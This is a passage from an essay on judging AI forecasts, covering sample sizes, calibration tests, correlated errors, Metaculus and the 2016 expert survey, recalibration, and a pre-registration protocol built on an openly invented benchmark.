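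| *AI 2027* | 2025 to 2027 | Dated story without probabilities | Pace multiplier, which isn't a proper score | The authors | Dated numbers, but not how to average them |
| Company deadlines | Six months to two years | Statements, mostly without probabilities | None | The companies and their critics | A rough date |
| METR's time horizon | To 31 December 2026 | Medians, some with percentiles | None | METR supplies the figure | The measure, but not its version or ceiling |
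| Cotra's ten tasks | To 31 December 2026 | Probabilities of about 80% or 20% | None | Cotra, with friends in reserve | Tasks and budget, but not the dates of interim scoring |

In most rows, the judge had made the forecast, organised it or had some other stake in it. Even the main analysis of the AI Digest survey, *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, was joint work by Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The rulings may still be right, but a reader drawing lessons from these misses has to allow for the judges' stakes and the small number of forecasts in each row.

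### How many forecasts it takes

In a simulation by Nikos Bosse, described in Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a noticeably worse forecaster beat a better one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. Lu (2025) cites this figure in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* to explain why small forecasting tests are unreliable.

Bosse gave each question a true probability, drawn evenly between 0% and 100%, then drew an outcome with that probability. One forecaster always stated the true probability. To make the other forecaster worse, Bosse converted each probability p to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), added random noise from a normal distribution, and converted the result back. A move from 94.5% to 99.5% is much larger in log odds than a move from 50% to 55%. This is right because moving from 94.5% to 99.5% raises the odds from about 17 to 1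 to 199 to 1.

When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 in log odds (which Lu calls a "50 percent noise level"), the noisy forecaster was off by 6.5 percentage points on average. It had the better average log score in 24% of the simulated 50-question tournaments. With twice as much noise, the share was 8%.

The better forecaster in this simulation was perfect. Real forecasters all make errors, so the gap between two of them is often smaller, and the better one will lose more often than it did here.

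We can extend the 24% figure to other sample sizes by treating the average difference in scores as normally distributed. The perfect forecaster would need about 270 questions to beat the first opponent 95% of the time, and about 70 to beat the noisier one. Showing that the difference is statistically significant takes more questions. Bosse found that even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, the result was significant less than half the time.

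A commenter asked whether a difference that can't be detected with 100 questions is worth caring about. Bosse replied that an error of 10 percentage points on every forecast matters. It matters more to someone who relies on thousands of forecasts than to a reader deciding whom to believe about a single forecast.

Another problem is that the winner of a tournament with many entrants may well not be one of the best forecasters. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) simulates 100 questions with true probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. A forecaster who knows all of these probabilities gets an average total Brier score of 16.75, but luck gives that total a standard deviation of about 1.8. Among hundreds of entrants, some of the less accurate ones will be lucky enough to beat nearly everybody. Counting how often someone finishes near the top makes this problem worse. *Challenges in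 evaluating forecaster performance* points out that such a count rewards overconfidence, because it ignores how badly the overconfident forecaster does in the other tournaments.

### Testing calibration

A reliability diagram groups forecasts by stated probability, such as all those between 75% and 85%, and plots how often the events in each group happened against that probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal, where the two are equal. Points that rise less steeply than the diagonal indicate overconfidence, because events given high probabilities happened less often than forecast and events given low probabilities happened more often.

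With few forecasts, observed frequencies vary widely by chance. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten forecasts at 80% could easily get anywhere from six to ten right. Measuring the frequency to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 forecasts at that level, and none of the eight cases has close to that many.

Two simple tests don't need groups. The first adds up the probabilities and compares the total with the number of events that happened. Dillon did this in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* for 41 questions about whether a development would happen by a given date. The Metaculus community's probabilities added up to about 17.5, but only 11 of the events happened. If the questions were independent and the probabilities correct, there would be a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer events happening.

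The second test compares the forecaster's Brier score with the score they should have expected. Someone who believes their forecast of p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p). *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* recommends this comparison because it accounts for question difficulty, since a forecaster who answers only easy questions should expect a low score. On Dillon's questions, the community's expected score was 0.2032 and its actual score was 0.2027.

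So the same community passed one test and did badly on the other. The algebra explains how. With y equal to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the actual score minus the expected score on one question is:

(p − y)² − p(1 − p) = (1 − 2p)(y − p)

The factor (1 − 2p) is positive for forecasts below 50% and negative for forecasts above it. Overestimating probabilities therefore makes the score better than expected below 50% and worse than expected above it, and the two effects can cancel out. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to ten events, of which two happen, and 70% to ten others, of which six happen. The probabilities add up to ten expected events and only eight happened, but the actual and expected Brier totals are both 4.2, so someone who ran only the second test would miss the bias.

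### When one surprise affects many questions

Dillon warned that his 2.5% was too low because progress in AI affects many questions at once. We can estimate how much this matters.

Suppose there are n forecasts whose errors are equally variable, and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average error is then 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. The average is only as informative as one from a smaller independent sample, of size:

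effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the eleven questions in the AI Digest survey had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, eleven misses would count as much as 11/(1 + 10 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent misses.

| Forecasts | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The effective number of questions never exceeds 1/ρ, however many are asked. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand questions count as about two independent questions. If the two forecasters' score differences had an average correlation of even 0.004, the effective number could not reach the 270 independent questions from the tournament example.

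Nobody has measured the correlation well for AI forecasts. A value of 0.5 is plausible for benchmarks that one new model can raise together, as Minerva and o3 did. That value is probably too high for the whole AI Digest survey, where the group overestimated on some questions and underestimated on others.

A much smaller correlation would still weaken Dillon's result. If the errors on his 41 questions had an average correlation of 0.05, the chance of so few events would rise from 2.5% to about 12%. Correlation is less likely to explain his other finding, that only 2 of 16 numerical results fell inside the middle half of the forecast distribution. For independent, calibrated forecasts, the chance of two or fewer is 0.2%. A surprise about the overall speed of AI would have pushed most results to the same side, but eight pointed to faster or less safe progress than forecast and eight to the opposite.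 The more likely explanation is that the distributions were too narrow.

More questions therefore help mainly if their answers depend on different things. Ten language-model benchmarks in one year make a poor sample. It would be better to forecast two benchmarks, a revenue figure, a robotics test and a chip price every year for five years.

### Does Metaculus beat chance on AI?

A larger record led to a dispute in 2023 about whether Metaculus forecasts of AI were better than guessing. In *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, Vasco Grilo noted that the site's track-record page gave the community a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, compared with 0.126 on all questions. Forecasting 50% on every question scores 0.25, so he described the AI forecasts as performing "close to randomly".

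Metaculus replied that the 0.237 came from a small subset of its AI questions. On all 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI, the community scored 0.207. The company also argued that a well-calibrated forecaster could get such a score, because even a perfectly calibrated one does worse than 0.207 on average when a question's true probability is between 30% and 70%. In its simulation, a perfectly calibrated community scored worse than 0.207 on these 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time.

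The two sides mean different things by chance:

| Strategy | Brier score |
|---|---|
| A random probability for each question | 0.33 |
| 50% for every question | 0.25 |
| 36.5% for every question, the share of "yes" answers in Grilo's data | 0.232 |
| Metaculus community, smaller set of questions | 0.237 |
| Metaculus community, all 64 questions | 0.207 |

The community clearly beats random numbers, but its lead over a constant 50% is less certain. In Lu's test of language models on 334 Metaculus questions, one model scored 0.2066, almost the same as the community, with a standard error of 0.0129. If scores vary as much from question to question in the AI set, the standard error for 64 questions would be about 0.03. The community's lead of 0.043 over a constant 50% would then be about one and a half standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The evidence would be weaker if the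 questions were correlated.

On numerical questions, the evidence against pure luck is much stronger. When Metaculus resampled its 88 resolved questions, the community did as badly as a uniform distribution in less than 0.1% of the resamples. But a uniform distribution is easy to beat, and a forecast of no change would often do so too.

The community seems to have known something about AI, but these scores don't show that its forecasts were much better than those of a simple rule. As a commenter pointed out, Metaculus was also assessing its own product, but it directed people to its public data and offered to share the code.

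### The 2016 expert survey

A 2016 survey has a much longer window. AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning researchers how many years it would take for each of 32 narrow tasks to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023) scored the median answers in February 2023. He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones and estimated that the experts had expected about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21.

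He then compared this score with those of altered versions of the same forecasts. The experts would have scored 0.27 (0.26 in his summary) if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. When he randomly swapped the forecasts among the tasks, the score was 0.31. Levermore took this as slight evidence that the experts were right about both the overall speed of progress and which tasks would come first.

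A constant forecast is a harder test. Someone who expected 9 of the 32 milestones to be met, but had no idea which ones, could have given each a 28% chance and would have scored 0.216. The experts barely did better. Giving the tasks different probabilities risked a worse score, and the experts' knowledge of individual tasks did little more than offset that risk.

Most of their penalty comes from a few tasks. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the nearest probability the experts had given, so 24 tasks counted as 10% forecasts. AI achieved six of those 24, which account for about 70% of the total penalty. At least four of the six, including writing Python code and answering open-ended questions, depended on better language models, so much of the error again comes from one shared surprise.

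The result also depends on the judge. The survey defined a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Outsiders can't observe that, so Levermore counted only public achievements. He was 90% confident that the true number of milestones was between 7 and 15. According to Rethink Priorities' copy of his post, he changed his mind about two of them, including winning at the video game *StarCraft*. Those two changes moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21, which removed a third of the experts' lead over a constant 50% forecast.

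The way the survey asked its questions also mattered. When asked when AI would have a 50% chance of creating a top-forty song, the median respondent said in ten years. When asked how likely this was within ten years, the median respondent said 27.5%. The two answers should match, and a scorer would reach different verdicts depending on which one they used.

The survey would be worth scoring again now. Its median answers gave 28 of the 32 tasks at least even odds of being achieved by 2026, the survey's ten-year mark, but gave only eight tasks those odds by 2023.

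### Overconfidence without an outcome

It's sometimes possible to show that a group is overconfident before any of its forecasts resolve. In late 2024, Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher, asked readers of his website to make 30 forecasts about AI in 2027 and 2030. He asked for a 90% confidence interval for each quantity.

Respondents to one question gave intervals for the share of participants in a well-known programming contest that the best AI system would beat. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, found that the intervals were so narrow and spread out that no possible answer lay inside more than half of them, which means at least half of the respondents will be wrong whatever happens. Any of them could have avoided being wrong by entering 0% to 100%. He reports the same overconfidence on all the questions.

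This is stronger evidence of overconfidence than an ordinary miss. When a result falls outside most people's intervals on one question, they can blame an unusual year. Here, no result could have made 90% of them right. But the method can't identify which respondents are overconfident. A few may have given sensible intervals, and the others could be expecting too much of AI or too little.

Carlini's respondents did worse than those in the AI Digest survey, where about 77.5% of the 80% intervals contained the result. But different people answered, and Carlini asked about dates further ahead.

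### Accuracy and the length of the window

The available data only partly support the expectation that forecasts about the distant future are less accurate than forecasts about next month. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav analysed about 45,000 forecasts from Metaculus and a similar number from PredictionBook, a less formal site. The forecasts covered all subjects, with windows from a day to ten years.

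Forecasts on the same question generally became more accurate as the resolution date approached, but across different questions the length of the window made almost no difference to accuracy. The correlation between a forecast's Brier score and its distance from the resolution was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. Forecasts on questions with longer windows were slightly more accurate, although on Metaculus the effect could easily be chance.

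This doesn't mean people can predict events ten years away as well as events ten days away, because they ask different questions about the distant future. Many long-range questions are about dramatic events that probably won't happen, and forecasters can score well by giving them low probabilities. Whether a share price will rise next week may be close to a coin flip. niplav also suspects that accuracy will fall for windows longer than those in the data.

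For AI, the useful comparison is between forecasts of the same milestone made at different times. Few of these forecasts have long windows. When Grilo retrieved the Metaculus data in 2023, only eight yes/no questions on any subject had a forecast from five years before they resolved. A forecaster's good record on questions that closed within a few months is therefore weak evidence that their five-year view of AI is accurate.

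### Correcting old errors in new forecasts

If a forecaster keeps making the same mistake, we can adjust their next forecasts to remove it. This is called recalibration. A common formula works in log odds:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

If b is less than 1, it moves every forecast towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence. If b is more than 1, it moves each forecast towards 0% or 100% (extremising). The number a moves all the forecasts in the same direction, either towards "yes" or towards "no".

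For Dillon's 41 questions, the average forecast was 43%, but 27% of the events happened. Roughly halving the odds of every forecast would have corrected this overestimate, changing a forecast of 50% to 33% and one of 80% to 67%.

A correction learned when people expected too much makes forecasts worse if people now expect too little. The domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a different group from the Metaculus community, gave an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 an 8.6% chance. Halving their odds in the same way would have lowered that to 4.5% and raised their log penalty from 2.45 to 3.10.

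The direction of forecasters' errors on Metaculus can change quickly or differ between kinds of question. Dillon found weak evidence that forecasters expected AI developments too soon. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 111 questions that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, of which 69 had resolved by June 2023. In that set, forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Applying a single correction to all these forecasts would have improved some and made others worse.

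Extremising has a similar weakness. Metaculus publishes a second forecast that gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the result away from 50%. On the 64 yes/no questions about AI, this forecast scored 0.182, better than the community's 0.207. On numerical questions, it was slightly worse than the community, with a CRPS of 0.103 against 0.096. Metaculus explained in the comments that the community was already overconfident on its worst numerical questions, and extremising made the overconfidence worse.

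Recalibration works best with many similar questions that resolve quickly, because forecasters can then update the correction as their errors change. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of experiments with forecasting bots, found such adjustments worthwhile. Short-term forecasts of AI capabilities usually produce only a handful of correlated results a year, so widening the distributions is safer than shifting them. Dillon's numerical questions and Carlini's survey both suggest that people's ranges are too narrow, and a wider range does little harm if the next surprise is in the opposite direction.

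### A protocol for one milestone

Since a forecaster can rarely collect hundreds of independent results, each result has to be as clear as possible. The table lists what to specify beforehand, with an example for an invented milestone on an invented benchmark, RepairBench. The benchmark has 400 faults in real software for an AI system to find and repair, and the record at the start is 52%.

| What to fix | Invented entry |
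|---|---|
| Text | "The highest score on RepairBench on 30 June 2027 will be 75% or more." Systems may use any software tools, and unreleased systems count. |
| Source and version | The maintainers' public leaderboard for version 2.1, with all 400 tasks and one attempt at each. |
| Window | 1 January to 30 June 2027. The date on which the leaderboard lists the score decides. |
| Full distribution | 10% chance of a score below 55%, 25% below 60%, 50% below 67%, 75% below 75%, 90% below 84%. Probability is spread evenly between these points, from 52% to 95%. |
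| Baselines | Score: 52% for no change, 64% for the trend of the past six months. Milestone: 15%, because similar tests saw as large a rise in 3 of 20 half-years. |
| Scoring and aggregation | CRPS for the score and log penalty for the milestone. Each is averaged with equal weights over all five questions registered on the same day. |
| Void questions | If nobody submits a new score, 52% stands. If the maintainers replace version 2.1, its last listed score stands. The question is void only if the leaderboard's records are lost, and the forecaster still reports it. |
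| Judge | A named person, and a named deputy, who work neither with the forecaster nor for an AI company. The ruling on 31 July 2027 is final. |
| Time-stamp | Published on 31 December 2026, with a copy in a public web archive. Later changes appear as dated additions. |
| Change of belief | The forecaster gives a 30% chance to AI doing most software engineering by the end of 2028. This will become 6% if the score is below 60%, 21% if it is from 60% to just under 75%, and 72% if it is 75% or more. |

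If nobody publishes a score, the old record stands. Companies are more likely to publish good scores than bad ones, so voiding the question instead would mostly remove cases of slow progress. Someone could also register twenty forecasts privately and later reveal only the ones that came true. Publishing all five forecasts at once and averaging over them makes that impossible for this set.

Suppose the record on 30 June is 71%, so the milestone resolves as "no". The forecaster gave "no" a 75% chance, for a log penalty of 0.29, while the baseline gave it 85%, for a penalty of 0.16. The baseline did slightly better on the milestone alone.

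The forecaster does better when the full distribution is scored. Its CRPS is 3.2 percentage points, compared with 7 for the trend and 19 for no change. Part of that lead comes from comparing a distribution with single numbers, but the forecaster's median was also closer to the result than the trend was, missing by 4 points rather than 7. Registering only the yes/no question would have hidden this advantage.

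The entry on belief comes from two further estimates. The forecaster gives a score of 75% or more a 60% chance if AI will do most software engineering by the end of 2028, and a 10% chance if it won't. The overall chance of such a score is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%, which matches the distribution. Such a score would raise the forecaster's belief from 30% to 0.18/0.25, or 72%. The three possible beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average 30%, as they must for a consistent forecaster.

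A score of 71% lowers the forecaster's belief from 30% to 21%, even though it is above their median, because they had judged that a world close to automated software engineering would probably see an even higher score. The drop may feel wrong, since progress was faster than they had expected. But because they wrote that judgment down, they couldn't simply cite the 71% as support for their view. They would need to explain why they no longer believed the judgment.

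A forecaster who wants interim scores can list the scoring dates in advance, as Cotra could have done, or use the methods in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*. These methods give a range for the average difference between two forecasters' scores. The range stays valid however often someone checks the scores, and it requires no assumptions about how the forecasts or outcomes are distributed.

### What pre-registration changed in science

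Medicine and psychology have much more experience with pre-registration than AI forecasting does. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease that a US government institute funded. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 reported one.

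Some psychology journals offer Registered Reports, which they accept based on the study plan, before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) found that 44% of these papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers.

Both comparisons have other possible explanations. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved by 2000, which left less for a new drug to add. Psychologists may choose Registered Reports for ideas they doubt. Still, the differences are large and in the direction one would expect if researchers had previously chosen their outcomes and analyses after seeing the data. Forecasters have the same freedom when they choose a closing date, a benchmark version or an average.

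Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* that preregistration doesn't fix a weak link between a theory and its predictions. In AI forecasting, if a RepairBench score has little to do with automated software engineering, time-stamping the forecast won't make the score relevant, and the forecaster's 60% and 10% will be wrong. But publishing those numbers lets other people challenge the link before the result arrives.

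A forecaster can follow a fixed plan and still correct an obvious mistake. If the maintainers of RepairBench discover in April that a tenth of the tasks are impossible, the forecaster can publish the registered score alongside a second score on the remaining tasks, and label the second one a later analysis.
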